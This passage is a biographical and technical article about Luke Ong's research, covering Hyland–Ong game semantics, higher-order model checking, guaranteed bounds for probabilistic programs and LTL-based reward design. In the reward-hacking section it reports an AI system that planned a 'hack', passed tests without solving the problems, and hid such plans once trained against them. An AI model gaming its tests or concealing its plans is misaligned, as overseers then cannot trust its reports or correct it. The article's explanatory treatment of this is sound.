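# C.-H. Luke Ong: career and research, from programming-language semantics at Oxford to AI at NTU Singapore

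## Education and the game model of programs, 1981–2000

C.-H. Luke Ong is a theoretical computer scientist who taught at Oxford from 1994 to 2022 and now works at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. NTU's staff page, *Dr. Luke Ong*, lists Ong as vice president for AI and the digital economy and dean of the College of Computing and Data Science. Ong first became prominent for Hyland–Ong games, a mathematical account of what programs mean, which Ong and the Cambridge mathematician Martin Hyland devised in the early 1990s.

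Ong won Singapore's President's Scholarship in 1981 and went to Trinity College, Cambridge, where he earned a degree in mathematics in 1984 and a postgraduate diploma in computer science in 1985, according to his NTU biography. He completed a doctorate at Imperial College London in 1988. In *The Lazy Lambda Calculus* (1988), he thanks his supervisors, Samson Abramsky and John Darlington, and credits Abramsky with suggesting the topic in April 1986.

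NTU and the University of Oxford give different dates for the next few years. NTU lists Ong as a Prize Research Fellow at Trinity from 1988 to 1994. Oxford dates the fellowship to 1992–1993, after a brief lectureship at the National University of Singapore in 1991. A fellowship that began in 1988, with a break for Singapore, would fit both accounts, though neither university says so. Both agree that Ong moved to Oxford in 1994.

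### The lazy lambda calculus

Ong's thesis is in the semantics of programming languages, a field that tries to define mathematically what a program means, independent of any machine that runs it. This has a practical use in compilers, which can safely replace a piece of code with a faster one only if the two mean the same thing. Checking that requires a definition of "the same".

Much of this work uses the lambda calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s to study the limits of computation (Burch, *Lambda calculus*, 2012). It has only three constructions: variables, the application of one term to another, and abstraction. The abstraction λx.M is the function that takes an input x and returns M. With arithmetic added, λx.x+1 applied to 3 gives 4. Inputs can also be functions. For example, λf.λx.f(f x) takes a function f and applies it twice. Programs whose functions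 take or return other functions are called higher-order programs.

The thesis starts from a mismatch between this theory and how programmers used it. Let Ω be a program that runs forever. The classical theory equates Ω with λx.Ω, the function that runs forever on any input, because neither produces anything useful. But most implementations of functional languages were lazy, meaning that they stopped evaluating when they reached an abstraction and left its body unevaluated. In these implementations, λx.Ω halts at once while Ω never does, so a programmer can tell them apart. Ong reworked the classical notions of a meaningful term, a theory and a model to agree with lazy evaluation.

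Ong and Abramsky took this further in *Full abstraction in the lazy lambda calculus* (1993). A model is fully abstract for a language when it gives two programs the same meaning exactly when they behave the same inside every larger program. The natural model of the lazy calculus is not fully abstract, even with an added operator that detects whether its argument halts. It becomes fully abstract if the operator is parallel, running two arguments side by side and halting when either does. Ong and Abramsky also derived a smaller model that is fully abstract for the calculus with the one-argument operator. For the pure calculus, they reduced the problem to whether adding certain projection operators creates new distinctions between existing terms.

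### The full abstraction problem for PCF

The same trouble with parallelism had already appeared in PCF, a small functional language that Dana Scott introduced as a logical calculus and Gordon Plotkin recast as a programming language in 1977. PCF is a typed lambda calculus whose types are natural numbers, booleans and the function types built from them. It has successor, predecessor, a test for zero, conditionals and recursion. Two PCF terms are observationally equivalent if replacing one with the other in any complete program never changes the result.

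Scott's standard model interprets a function type as a space of continuous functions, with an extra value ⊥ for a computation that never finishes. Continuity means, roughly, that any finite piece of output depends on a finite piece of input. Plotkin showed that if two terms have the same meaning in the model, they are observationally equivalent. The converse fails because the model contains a function that PCF cannot express, "parallel or". This function returns true if either argument is true, even when the other never finishes, and false if both are false. PCF does one thing at a time, so a program has to start on one of the arguments, and if that argument runs forever, the program never reaches the other.

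It may not be obvious why an extra function should spoil the meanings of programs that never mention it. Consider two terms, T₀ and T₁, where Tᵢ is

λf. if f(true, Ω) then (if f(Ω, true) then (if f(false, false) then Ω else i) else Ω) else Ω

Each term runs three checks on f that together describe parallel or. No function definable in PCF passes all three, so T₀ and T₁ run forever on every argument definable in PCF, and no PCF program can distinguish them. In Scott's model, however, they are different functions, because T₀ returns 0 on parallel or and T₁ returns 1.

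Plotkin and Vladimir Sazonov showed that adding a parallel conditional to PCF makes Scott's model fully abstract. Robin Milner kept the language fixed and proved that PCF has exactly one fully abstract model of the usual ordered kind, but he built it out of PCF's own terms, so it added little to what one could learn from the syntax. The remaining problem was therefore partly philosophical. In *On Full Abstraction for PCF*, Hyland and Ong (2000) formulate it as a demand for an "abstract, synthetic account" of Milner's model. They use "abstract" to mean that the construction does not use PCF's syntax or evaluation rules, and "synthetic" to mean that it explains each function type in terms of its component types.

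Earlier attempts had involved a trade-off. Gérard Berry's stable functions were still functions, but they need not be sequential. The sequential algorithms of Berry and Pierre-Louis Curien captured step-by-step computation but were not functions, since two algorithms could compute the same function by different routes. Hyland and Ong also began with the steps of a computation, and recovered functions at the end.

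### How the games work

Hyland and Ong treat a computation as a dialogue between Player, which stands for the program, and Opponent, which stands for the environment that uses it. A program's meaning is a strategy, which fixes Player's reply, if there is one, at each point where it is Player's turn.

The moves at a given type form an arena, and each move is a question or an answer. The arena for natural numbers has a single question, which Opponent asks, and one possible answer for each number. The arena for a function type A ⇒ B is the arena for B with a copy of the arena for A attached beneath B's opening question. The roles are reversed in that copy, so Player asks and Opponent answers, because a function gets its input from its caller.

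Opponent opens the play, the players alternate, and the play ends when Player answers the opening question. Two rules govern what happens in between:

- **Justification.** A player may ask a question only while the question directly above it in the arena is still pending, and may answer only a pending question. Every move after the first carries a pointer back to the question that licenses it.
- **Well-bracketing.** Whoever answers must answer the most recent pending question, so questions and answers nest like parentheses.

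The successor function, which adds one to a number, shows the rules in operation. Its arena has two questions: q, which asks for the output, and q₁, which asks for the input. Opponent opens with q. Player does not yet know the input, so Player asks q₁, with a pointer to q. Opponent replies 3, pointing to q₁. That leaves q as the only pending question, and Player answers it with 4. The whole play is q · q₁ · 3 · 4, and two clauses are enough to describe the strategy for every input:

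- after q, play q₁;
- after q · q₁ · n, play n + 1.

The function that always returns 4 has a different strategy, because Player can answer q immediately without asking for the input. A strategy therefore records both a program's result and how the program reaches it.

The game model composes two functions by playing their strategies against each other in the arena they share and then hiding the moves made there. For example, when the successor function is composed with itself, Opponent first asks the outer function for its output. The outer function asks for its input, and this question opens play for the inner function, which asks Opponent for a number and receives 3. The inner function returns 4 to the outer function, which answers 5. Hiding the question and answer exchanged between the two functions leaves the play q · q₁ · 3 · 5. Hyland and Ong proved that this composition is associative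 and that their arenas and strategies form a cartesian closed category, the structure required to interpret the typed lambda calculus.

In the successor example the pointers are redundant. They start to matter when an argument is itself a function, because a program can call it several times and the same question then occurs several times in one play. Hyland and Ong give an example that they learned from the logician Robin Gandy and his student Giovanni Pani:

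- F₁ = λf. f(λy. f(λx. y))
- F₂ = λf. f(λy. f(λx. x))

When the two terms are each applied to λg. g 1, their plays consist of the same moves in the same order. At the sixth move Player asks for the value of a variable, and only the pointer shows which one. It leads to the third move if the variable is y and to the fifth if it is x.

Player must also choose each move by consulting only part of the history, called the view. Player finds the view by working backwards from Opponent's latest move. If that move is a question, Player keeps it and follows its pointer to the Player question that justified it, discarding everything between them. Wherever Player has answered one of Opponent's questions, Player discards the question, the answer and everything between them. Other moves stay. A strategy is innocent if the view alone determines Player's reply. Any question a player asks must also point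 to a move in that player's view.

An example of what well-bracketing and innocence exclude makes their purpose clearer. There are two sequential versions of "or". Left-or examines its first argument first, and right-or examines its second first. Curien had observed that no PCF program can take one of these as input and return true for left-or and false for right-or. Suppose Player tries to do this. Opponent asks for the result, Player calls the unknown "or", and Opponent asks for one of its two arguments. Player now knows which version it is. If Player answered the opening question at once, two later questions would still be pending, which breaks the bracketing rule.

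Player could instead supply "true" as the argument, wait for the "or" to return "true", and then answer the opening question. Each of these moves is legal, but the view at that point leaves out the exchange about the argument. It contains only the opening question, Player's call and the answer "true". This view is the same for left-or and right-or, so an innocent Player has to give the same reply to both.

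### Definability and the quotient

Ruling out two bad strategies does not show that the rules exclude all of them. Hyland and Ong's definability theorem does: every finite innocent strategy on a PCF type is the meaning of some PCF term. (They first prove it for PCF with an added case construct, then show that the addition makes no difference to observational equivalence.)

The proof constructs a program from the strategy, starting with Player's reply to the opening question. If there is no reply, the program is Ω. If the reply is a number, the program is that number. Otherwise Player asks a question of some argument f, so the program begins by calling f. Opponent may then ask for one of the inputs to f, and Player's behaviour while that request is pending forms a smaller strategy for computing the input. Or f may return a value c, and Player's behaviour from then on forms a smaller strategy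 for the rest of the program. By induction, each smaller strategy is defined by a term. The proof combines these terms into a program that calls f on the inputs and branches on the value returned. Innocence allows this split because it stops Player's behaviour in one part from depending on details of another that have left the view.

There is no surplus in this model comparable to parallel or, but it is still not fully abstract. Compare these two terms:

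- λx. if x then true else Ω
- λx. if x then (if x then true else Ω) else Ω

The first reads x once, and the second reads it again if the value is true. The game model represents them as different strategies because it tracks how programs compute, but no PCF program can tell them apart, since a PCF variable has the same value every time a program reads it. Scott's model also separates some equivalent programs, but it does so because it contains functions that no PCF program computes.

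Hyland and Ong therefore take a quotient, treating two strategies for a type A as equal if no test can distinguish them. A test is an innocent strategy that takes an input of type A and may produce a number. It distinguishes two strategies if it produces a number from one but not the same number from the other. A test uses only a finite part of itself to produce a number, so finite tests are enough, and by the definability theorem every finite test can be written as a PCF program. So two PCF programs have equal strategies in the quotient exactly when they are observationally equivalent, which makes the quotient fully abstract. Hyland and Ong also show that every computable innocent strategy, finite or not, is definable in PCF up to this equivalence.

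I think the quotient does more than stipulate observational equivalence, because its tests are strategies and its definition never mentions a PCF term, whereas Milner built his model from such terms. The definition is still awkward in that it quantifies over infinitely many tests. Martin Churchill, James Laird and Guy McCusker later removed this quantification in *A Concrete Representation of Observational Equivalence for PCF* (2010), which represents strategies so that indistinguishable ones are equal.

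### What Loader's theorem rules out

Achim Jung and Allen Stoughton had proposed a stricter standard for a solution. In finitary PCF, the fragment of PCF restricted to the booleans, each type has only finitely many elements in the fully abstract model, and they suggested that a good solution should provide a way to compute them. Such a method could also be used to decide whether two finitary programs are equivalent, by computing their meanings and comparing them. Whether this could be done was the first question on the list of open problems that Winskel, in *Full Abstraction for PCF and Related Languages*, recorded at the end of a workshop on the subject.

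Loader (2001) proved in *Finitary PCF is not decidable* that no algorithm decides equivalence even in the finitary fragment of PCF. No method, including games, can therefore compute the fully abstract model in the way Jung and Stoughton wanted. Hyland and Ong had thought that Gandy and Pani were pursuing an approach that would meet Jung and Stoughton's standard if it worked, but Loader's theorem shows that no approach can meet it.

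The difficulty in game semantics lies in the quotient. Before that step, everything is concrete. A finite strategy is a finite table of views and replies, and one can play two of them against each other move by move. But even the type of functions from booleans to booleans has infinitely many strategies, because a program can read the same input any number of times, so one cannot decide equivalence by running through all the tests. This is a real loss for anyone who wanted full abstraction as a method of calculation. Hyland and Ong, however, were asking what sequential higher-order computation is, apart from the syntax of PCF, and their answer to that question still stands.

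The games could also be adapted to other languages. Relaxing the bracketing rule allows programs that jump out of a computation early, and relaxing innocence allows programs with memory they can update. In *Games and Full Abstraction for the Lazy Lambda-Calculus*, Abramsky and McCusker (1995) used games to construct a fully abstract model of a lazy lambda calculus, the kind of language Ong had studied as a doctoral student.

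### Independent solutions and the Alonzo Church Award

Abramsky, Radha Jagadeesan and Pasquale Malacaria found a solution independently of Hyland and Ong, and in 1993 the two groups issued a joint announcement, *Games and Full Abstraction for PCF*. In it they described their models before the quotient and observed that the two seemed very close despite their different presentations. In Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria's model, Player's reply depends only on Opponent's last move. This condition is simpler than innocence, but the notion of a move is subtler. Hanno Nickau published a third approach in 1994, starting from dialogues that the logician Stephen Kleene had studied. Hyland and Ong judged that Nickau had discovered innocence independently.

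Hyland and Ong also acknowledged earlier work. Kleene had already tried to explain this kind of computation through dialogues, and Sazonov had characterised the PCF-definable functions using machines in the 1970s. The bracketing rule came from Gandy, and Hyland learned its importance from him. Hyland and Ong do not otherwise say which of them contributed what, so the credit for the model belongs to both. BRICS, a Danish research centre, records that a 109-page preliminary version circulated in 1994. The final paper appeared in *Information and Computation* in 2000, in the same issue as the one by Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria.

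All six researchers shared the 2017 Alonzo Church Award for Outstanding Contributions to Logic and Computation. The citation, in SIGLOG's *Winners of the 2017 Alonzo Church Award* (2017), honours them for "a fully-abstract semantics for higher-order computation through the introduction of game models", and for the models' applied impact. NTU's biography calls the work with Hyland a "solution" to the full abstraction problem. SIGLOG, the professional body for logic in computing, claims only "significant insight" into it, which seems the better description given Loader's result. SIGLOG also suggests that the more important contribution may have been the general framework, which researchers have since extended to languages with state, exceptions, probability and concurrency, and used to verify programs.

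## Oxford, higher-order model checking and probabilistic programming, 1994–2022

Ong became a university lecturer at Oxford in 1994, a reader in 2002 and a professor in 2004, according to the University of Oxford. Ong was also a fellow of Merton College from 1994 to 2022, and directed the studies of its computer science undergraduates. According to NTU, Ong supervised well over 60 doctoral students and postdocs at Oxford. Ong was general chair of the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science (LICS), a leading annual conference, from 2013 to 2015, and founding vice chair of SIGLOG from 2014 to 2019.

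During these years Ong's research moved from defining what programs mean to using algorithms to check what they do. On Merton College's page *Professor Chih-Hao Luke Ong*, he describes his more recent work as "motivated by problems of an algorithmic nature".

### Model checking and recursion schemes

Model checking is a way to verify that a system has a desired property, such as never reaching a deadlock. One builds an abstract model of the system, and an algorithm decides whether the model has the property. In their tutorial *Higher-Order Model Checking*, Kobayashi and Ong (2016) call the technique a truly successful application of logic to computer science and note that its pioneers won the 2007 Turing Award.

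Most of that success was with programs in languages like C. Ong's lecture abstract *Model Checking Higher-Order Computation* describes the challenge of extending the technique to higher-order programs. These are harder to analyse because a program may call a function it received as input, and the text at that point does not show which code will run. *Recursion Schemes and Games* (Ong, 2011) compares the two standard alternatives. Type-based analysis scales well but is often imprecise, while theorem proving is accurate but usually needs a person to guide it.

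Ong's models were higher-order recursion schemes, which are sets of typed rewriting rules that generate a single, possibly infinite, tree. Here is a small one:

- S = F c
- F x = a x (F (b x))

Rewriting replaces the capital letters with their definitions, starting from S. The small letters stay and label the nodes of the tree, where a has two children, b has one and c has none. S becomes F c, which becomes a c (F (b c)). The root is therefore a, its left child is c, and its right child is whatever F (b c) generates. Another step gives a c (a (b c) (F (b (b c)))). Continuing forever produces this tree:

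```
a
├── c
└── a
    ├── b ── c
    └── a
        ├── b ── b ── c
        └── a
            └── ...
```

If *a* marks a choice, *b* reads from a file and *c* closes it, the tree describes a program that chooses how many times to read a file, reads it that many times and closes it. The tree also has one infinite path, down the right-hand side, on which the program keeps choosing and never touches the file.

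A natural property to check is that c eventually follows every b. A tree automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads a tree from the root down, can express this property. Kobayashi and Ong's *A Type System Equivalent to the Modal Mu-Calculus Model Checking* (2009) gives one with two states, which I will call "clear" and "waiting". It starts in "clear" and switches to "waiting" when it reads b. At a, it sends a copy of itself down each branch in its current state, and at c it accepts. It accepts an infinite path that stays in "clear" but rejects one that stays in "waiting". It therefore accepts the tree above.

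Schemes also have an order, which measures how deeply functions take other functions as inputs. A tree has order 0, a function from trees to trees has order 1, and a function that takes an order-1 function as input has order 2. The order of a scheme is the highest order of any of its functions, so the example has order 1.

### The 2006 theorem

Ong (2006) proved in *On model-checking trees generated by higher-order recursion schemes* that an algorithm can decide whether the tree generated by any recursion scheme has a given property expressible in monadic second-order logic. This logic can quantify over nodes and sets of nodes, and the standard temporal logics all translate into it.

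Ong also showed that the problem is n-EXPTIME-complete for schemes of order n when the property is written in the modal mu-calculus, a logic that is equally expressive about a tree as seen from its root. The running time can grow as a tower of n exponentials: 2 to a power of the input size at order 1, 2 to the power of such a number at order 2, and so on. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any solvable within such a bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

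Broadbent, Carayol and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Recursion Schemes and Collapsible Pushdown Automata*, trace the earlier results. Michael Rabin had proved decidability for the infinite binary tree, and later work covered the trees of order-1 schemes. In 2002 Teodor Knapik, Damian Niwiński and Paweł Urzyczyn reached every finite order, but only for schemes that satisfy a condition called safety. Roughly, an argument in a safe scheme cannot contain a parameter of lower order than the argument itself. This order-2 scheme is unsafe:

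- S = H a
- H z = F (g z)
- F φ = φ (φ (F h))

H passes F the function g z, which has order 1 but contains the order-0 parameter z. Functional programmers often do this, for example when they fix one input of a two-input function and pass on the result, so removing the restriction mattered.

NTU's biography describes Ong's paper as having "co-initiated" higher-order model checking, and the credit is rightly shared. In 2026, ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, gave its *Test of Time Award* to Knapik, Niwiński and Urzyczyn for their 2002 paper, which the citation credits with opening up the field. Ong removed the safety condition and established the exact complexity of the general problem.

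The proof depends on game semantics. A scheme's tree is hard to analyse directly because it may have infinitely many different subtrees. Ong instead used a "computation tree", which lays out the rules one inside another without substituting arguments for variables. This tree has only finitely many different subtrees, but it no longer shows the order of events. Ong recovered that order by defining traversals, which are routes through the computation tree that can jump.

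In the first example, the path that goes right and then left has the labels a, a, b, c. Its traversal enters F with the argument c and reaches a. It then turns right, enters F again with the argument b x, and reaches another a. Turning left, it reaches the variable x, so it jumps to the argument of the latest call, b x. There it reaches b and then another x, which belongs to the earlier call, so it jumps to c. Deleting everything except the letters a, b and c from the traversal leaves a, a, b, c.

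These jumps work like the pointers in Hyland–Ong games, which connect each use of an argument to the call that supplied it. Ong used innocent strategies to prove that traversals correspond to paths in the generated tree. An ordinary tree automaton moves only downwards and cannot follow a jump, so Ong constructed one that guesses how a traversal will use each variable and later checks the guess. This reduces the problem to a game on a finite graph, which an algorithm can solve.

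### Reformulations with stacks and types

Kobayashi and Ong later called the 2006 algorithm "rather complex and probably hard to understand". Two reformulations made the theorem more accessible.

*Collapsible Pushdown Automata and Recursion Schemes* (2008), by Hague, Murawski and colleagues including Ong, presented a type of machine equivalent to recursion schemes. A pushdown automaton has finitely many states and a stack, and can add or remove symbols only at the top. In the higher-order version, the stack can contain other stacks, nested to several levels, and the machine can copy or remove a whole stack at once. Knapik, Niwiński and Urzyczyn had shown that such machines generate the same trees as safe schemes. Hague and colleagues added a link from each symbol to a stack somewhere below it, and an operation called collapse, which removes everything above the linked stack. The links let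 the machine return to the context in which an argument originated. Machines of order n with these links generate exactly the same trees as schemes of order n, whether or not the schemes are safe.

An example from Urzyczyn illustrates the use of collapse. The input is a row of brackets followed by stars. The machine must find the last opening bracket that never closes, and check that the number of stars equals the number of opening brackets up to and including that one. It cannot identify this bracket while it is still reading the brackets. Hague and colleagues' machine copies its top stack at each opening bracket and adds a symbol linked to the stack below. At each closing bracket it removes a symbol. When the first star arrives, the top symbol corresponds to the last unclosed bracket, and collapse returns the machine to the stack as it was just before that bracket. Each further star then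 removes one stack.

Hague and colleagues also gave a direct proof that the corresponding games on these machines are solvable. Together with the equivalence, this yields a new proof of the 2006 theorem. Broadbent and colleagues, again including Ong, used the machines to compute more than yes-or-no answers. Given a scheme and a property, their algorithm constructs a new scheme that generates the same tree, but with a mark on every node that has the property.

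Kobayashi and Ong's reformulation uses types, which are more familiar to programmers. They construct a type system from the automaton, and prove that a scheme has a valid typing exactly when the automaton accepts its tree. In the file example, a term has type "clear" if the automaton accepts its tree when it starts in that state, and likewise for "waiting". To type F x = a x (F (b x)), start with the left branch, which requires x to have type "clear". In the right branch b comes before x and switches the automaton to "waiting", so x needs that type too. This suggests the type

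F : clear ∧ waiting → clear

which means that F takes a tree with both types and returns one with type "clear". The recursive call is consistent with this, because if x has type "waiting" then b x has both types. Since c also has both types, F c has type "clear". A few finite checks have therefore settled a question about an infinite tree. The full system also tracks which states recur forever, in order to reject infinite paths that stay in "waiting".

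If the sizes of the types and the automaton are bounded by a constant, the typing algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the scheme, whereas Ong's original algorithm is still n-fold exponential.

### Running times in practice

A practical tool may still be possible despite the tower of exponentials, because the bound describes the hardest schemes of each size, and schemes that come from actual programs may be much easier to check. Some useful properties are also easier to check in the worst case. Kobayashi and Ong showed in *Complexity of Model Checking Recursion Schemes for Fragments of the Modal Mu-Calculus* (2011) that the bound has one fewer exponential for a class of automata relevant to checking how programs use resources such as files.

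Running the checkers gives more direct evidence. In *A Type-Directed Abstraction Refinement Approach to Higher-Order Model Checking*, Ramsay, Neatherway and Ong (2014) presented a checker called PREFACE, at a time when the largest problems in the literature had several hundred rules. PREFACE collects types that show the property holds and types that show it fails, until one set is enough to decide whether the property holds. In each round, it builds a rough graph of the scheme's computations, merging arguments that have the same known types. It then extracts new types from the graph, so it adds detail only where the problem requires it.

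Ramsay and colleagues compared PREFACE with other checkers, allowing each two minutes per problem on a four-core machine. The table gives some of their results.

| Problem | Origin | Rules | Order | PREFACE | Fastest other checker |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| map filter | OCaml program | 143 | 5 | 0.51 s | 0.13 s |
| zip | OCaml program | 210 | 3 | 0.58 s | 15.10 s |
| cfa-life2 | program-flow analysis | 898 | 14 | 1.46 s | 5.94 s |
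| exp2-12800 | artificial | 12,806 | 2 | 92.19 s | none finished |
| exp4-1600 | artificial | 1,608 | 4 | 71.06 s | none finished |
| exp4-3200 | artificial | 3,208 | 4 | did not finish | none finished |

The order-14 result is striking because the worst-case bound at that order is a tower of 14 exponentials. The largest problems are less informative about real software, because they are artificial and so regular that PREFACE solved each in exactly three rounds. Most of the problems from OCaml programs had fewer than 100 rules, and an older checker, TRECS, was usually faster than PREFACE on them.

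Ramsay and colleagues also constructed problems that their method handles poorly. One had only 1,604 rules and was of order 1, but PREFACE needed 3,202 rounds and nearly four hours to solve it. A modified version that extracted more types per round took 41 seconds. They found no such behaviour in the existing collection of test problems.

Another obstacle is that recursion schemes handle only finite data, whereas most programs use integers. In *Predicate Abstraction and CEGAR for Higher-Order Model Checking* (2011), Kobayashi, Sato and Unno replaced integers with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is positive. If the checker then reports an error that the real program cannot produce, the method adds questions and tries again. In *Combining Higher-Order Model Checking with Refinement Type Inference* (2019), Sato, Iwayama and Kobayashi still described finding the right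 questions as a bottleneck, although they considered higher-order model checking more precise than its main automatic rival. The method is therefore of some use despite its worst-case bound, but these results do not show that it scales to large everyday programs.

### Guaranteed bounds for probabilistic programs

Late in his Oxford period, Ong also worked on probabilistic programming, which is closer to machine learning. A probabilistic program describes a statistical model, including its random choices and the observed data. A general-purpose algorithm then performs Bayesian inference, using the data to update the initial probabilities (the prior distribution) to new ones (the posterior distribution).

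An inference algorithm can return a wrong answer without warning. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, illustrate this with a lost pedestrian, who starts at a random distance of up to 3 km from home on a long road. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until reaching home. A step counter, with a typical error of 0.1 km, then shows that the pedestrian walked 1.1 km in total. The problem is to infer the starting point from this reading.

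Beutner and colleagues tried two standard methods. Importance sampling runs the program many times and weights each run by how well it fits the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to search for likely values. The two methods gave clearly different answers. Methods that compute the posterior exactly could not be used to check them, because those methods do not allow unbounded recursion and the pedestrian may take any number of steps.

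Their solution computes lower and upper bounds on the posterior probability that the answer lies in any given range. It uses SPCF, a version of PCF with real numbers, an operation that draws a random number between 0 and 1, and another that weights the current run. The list of random draws determines the whole run. For instance, the draws 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 put the start at 0.3 km, then send the pedestrian 0.2 km away from home and 0.7 km back towards it. The total is 0.9 km, and the weight of the run is the probability density of the observed 1.1 km given that total. The posterior comes from adding up the weights of all possible runs, an integral over infinitely many lists of draws.

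Beutner and colleagues replace the individual draws with intervals. For example, if the first draw lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the pedestrian starts between 0.6 and 0.9 km from home. If the pedestrian then walks between 0.9 and 1 km towards home, the run ends there, with a weight between about 0.54 and 2.42. The draws for the start and the step each fall in their interval with probability 0.1, and the direction is towards home with probability 0.5, so this group of runs has probability 0.005 and contributes between 0.0027 and 0.0121 to the total for starting points in that range. Adding up such contributions gives bounds for the whole program, and narrower intervals make them tighter. Dividing these by bounds on the total weight of all runs gives bounds on the posterior.

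Recursion needs a further step because no finite list of cases covers every possible walk. After a set depth, a type system bounds the result and weight of the rest of the run. For the pedestrian, it gives only a lower bound of zero on the remaining distance. But if the pedestrian has already walked far more than 1.1 km, that bound is enough to show that the run has very little weight.

Beutner and colleagues proved that the true posterior always lies between the bounds and that, under mild conditions, the bounds can be made as tight as one likes. Their tool, GuBPI, took 84 minutes on the pedestrian problem. The importance sampling result fell within the bounds, but the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result fell outside them, so it was wrong. A standard statistical test of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result was still inconclusive after 32 hours.

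On 18 probability estimates, GuBPI was generally slower than an existing tool but often gave tighter bounds. In three cases the two tools' bounds contradicted each other, and a simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI's, which suggests errors in the earlier work.

GuBPI's main limitation is that its running time grows exponentially with the number of random variables. For one mixture model, GuBPI took 39 seconds in one dimension, while the statistical test took an hour. In two dimensions, GuBPI took four hours and the test took an hour and a half. Beutner and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for testing inference software on small examples, where a guaranteed answer can reveal a bug.

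The interval method grew out of Beutner and Ong's *On Probabilistic Termination of Functional Programs with Continuous Distributions* (2021), which used it to compute lower bounds on the probability that a program halts. After leaving Oxford, Ong continued this research with Fabian Zaiser and Andrzej Murawski in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024), which developed guaranteed bounds for programs with loops and discrete random variables.

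## NTU Singapore and public positions on AI safety, 2022–2026

Ong joined NTU as a Distinguished University Professor in August 2022 and was its vice president for research from January 2023 to April 2024, according to *Prof Luke Ong*, his speaker biography for Singapore International Cyber Week. In May 2024 he moved to a new position, vice president for AI and the digital economy, and became founding dean of the College of Computing and Data Science. NTU announced that the college would train students to be "fluent in AI" and speed up joint work between computing and other disciplines. He still held both posts in 2026, according to NTU's *Faculty at CCDS*.

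Ong also became chief scientist of AI Singapore, a national research and development programme launched in 2017, and was responsible for its fundamental research. FCC Singapore's *Luke Ong*, a French Chamber of Commerce biography written when he was already vice president for research, calls him the "incoming" chief scientist. Teddy-Ang (2023) listed him as chief scientist in a presentation on 1 December 2023, so he took up the post during that year. It is less clear whether he still holds it. MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026), an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, named NTU's provost, Christian Wolfrum, as the programme's new head from July 2026 but did not mention the chief scientist.

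### From guardrails to temporal logic

NTU's *Accelerating research excellence* (2024) is an interview with Ong that the university's research magazine first printed in August 2023. Much of it concerns research strategy, including his hope that NTU would become the MIT or Caltech of the East. He was optimistic about AI and expected earlier detection of cancer, faster drug discovery, self-driving vehicles, robots that help care for the elderly, and online lessons that adapt to each student.

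When asked about concerns, Ong named data privacy, and plagiarism and intellectual property infringement by AI-generated art. He thought users, regulators, governments, developers and the people who compile datasets would all have to cooperate on these problems, but that companies should ultimately "include guardrails to ensure that their products do not cause harm", though he did not say what the guardrails should be.

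By 2025 Ong was giving technical talks on AI safety. In April he lectured at Peking University on *Reinforcement Learning and AI Safety* (2025), and in May he gave the opening keynote at a symposium in Budapest that NTU organised with the Hungarian Research Network. NTU's *Shaping the Future of Responsible AI* (2025) reports that he proposed using linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for properties of behaviour over time, to specify both the goals and the safety constraints of a reinforcement learning system. He also outlined a wider science of AI safety with four parts:

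- automated red teaming, which searches for a system's vulnerabilities
- machine unlearning, to remove unsafe capabilities
- mechanistic interpretability, to understand how language models work inside
- formal verification, to guarantee that systems are safe

Ong told the Budapest audience that AI systems must be "not only intelligent, but also interpretable and accountable". This is more specific than his position in the interview, but it is not evidence that he had become more worried, because the magazine had asked him general questions about AI in society, while the lectures were about his own research.

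### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. Many other tasks have no natural score, so someone has to design the reward.

Suppose a hospital robot must deliver medicine without entering a wet corridor. The designer awards 20 points for the delivery, deducts 1 for each step and deducts 5 for entering the corridor. The dry route takes 12 steps and scores 8. The wet route takes 4 steps and scores 11, so the robot learns to go through the wet corridor. Raising the penalty to 50 fixes this, but if the robot has a one-in-five chance of straying into the wet corridor on the dry route, its expected score there is −2, and it does better by never setting out.

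In reward hacking, a related failure, a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted. For example, the hospital robot could step in and out of the ward all day if it earned its 20 points for every arrival. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a report on research priorities that Ong helped to plan, describes an AI system that wrote "let's hack" and then found programs that passed its tests without solving the problems. The system learned to hide such plans when its developer trained it to avoid them.

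### What an LTL formula says

An LTL formula describes a whole run of a system, which may go on forever, and each run either satisfies the formula or does not. The formula for "eventually goal and always not hazard" is

◇goal ∧ □¬hazard

The diamond means "at some moment", the square means "at every moment", and ¬ means "not". The robot satisfies the formula if it reaches the ward at some point and never enters the wet corridor, before or after the delivery. The formula (¬hazard) U goal, where U means "until", requires the robot to stay out of the wet corridor only until it reaches the ward. The operators can also be combined, so □◇charged means that the robot is charged again and again without end, and ◇□charged means that it stays charged from some moment on.

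Chance affects most real tasks, so the usual aim is to find the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. The designer no longer has to decide how many extra steps it is worth taking to avoid a wet wheel.

A single formula still allows trade-offs between success and safety. One policy might deliver safely in 95% of runs and enter the water in the other 5%, while another never enters the water but delivers in only 90% of runs and waits forever in the rest. The first is more likely to satisfy the whole formula. To get the second, the designer must treat safety as a separate constraint, for instance by maximising the probability of delivery among policies that enter the water in at most 1% of runs. NTU's account of the keynote describes Ong's approach as constrained optimisation of this kind.

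### Turning formulas into rewards

The theorem Ong presented in Beijing comes from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), which he wrote with Le, Wagner, Witzman and Rabinovich. It concerns the simpler problem of maximising the probability of satisfying one specification. They wanted to translate any such specification into an ordinary reward, so that existing learning algorithms could be used on it. The translation had to be "optimality-preserving", meaning that every policy that earns the most reward must also have the highest probability of satisfying the specification. It also had to work when the probabilities that govern the agent's environment are unknown.

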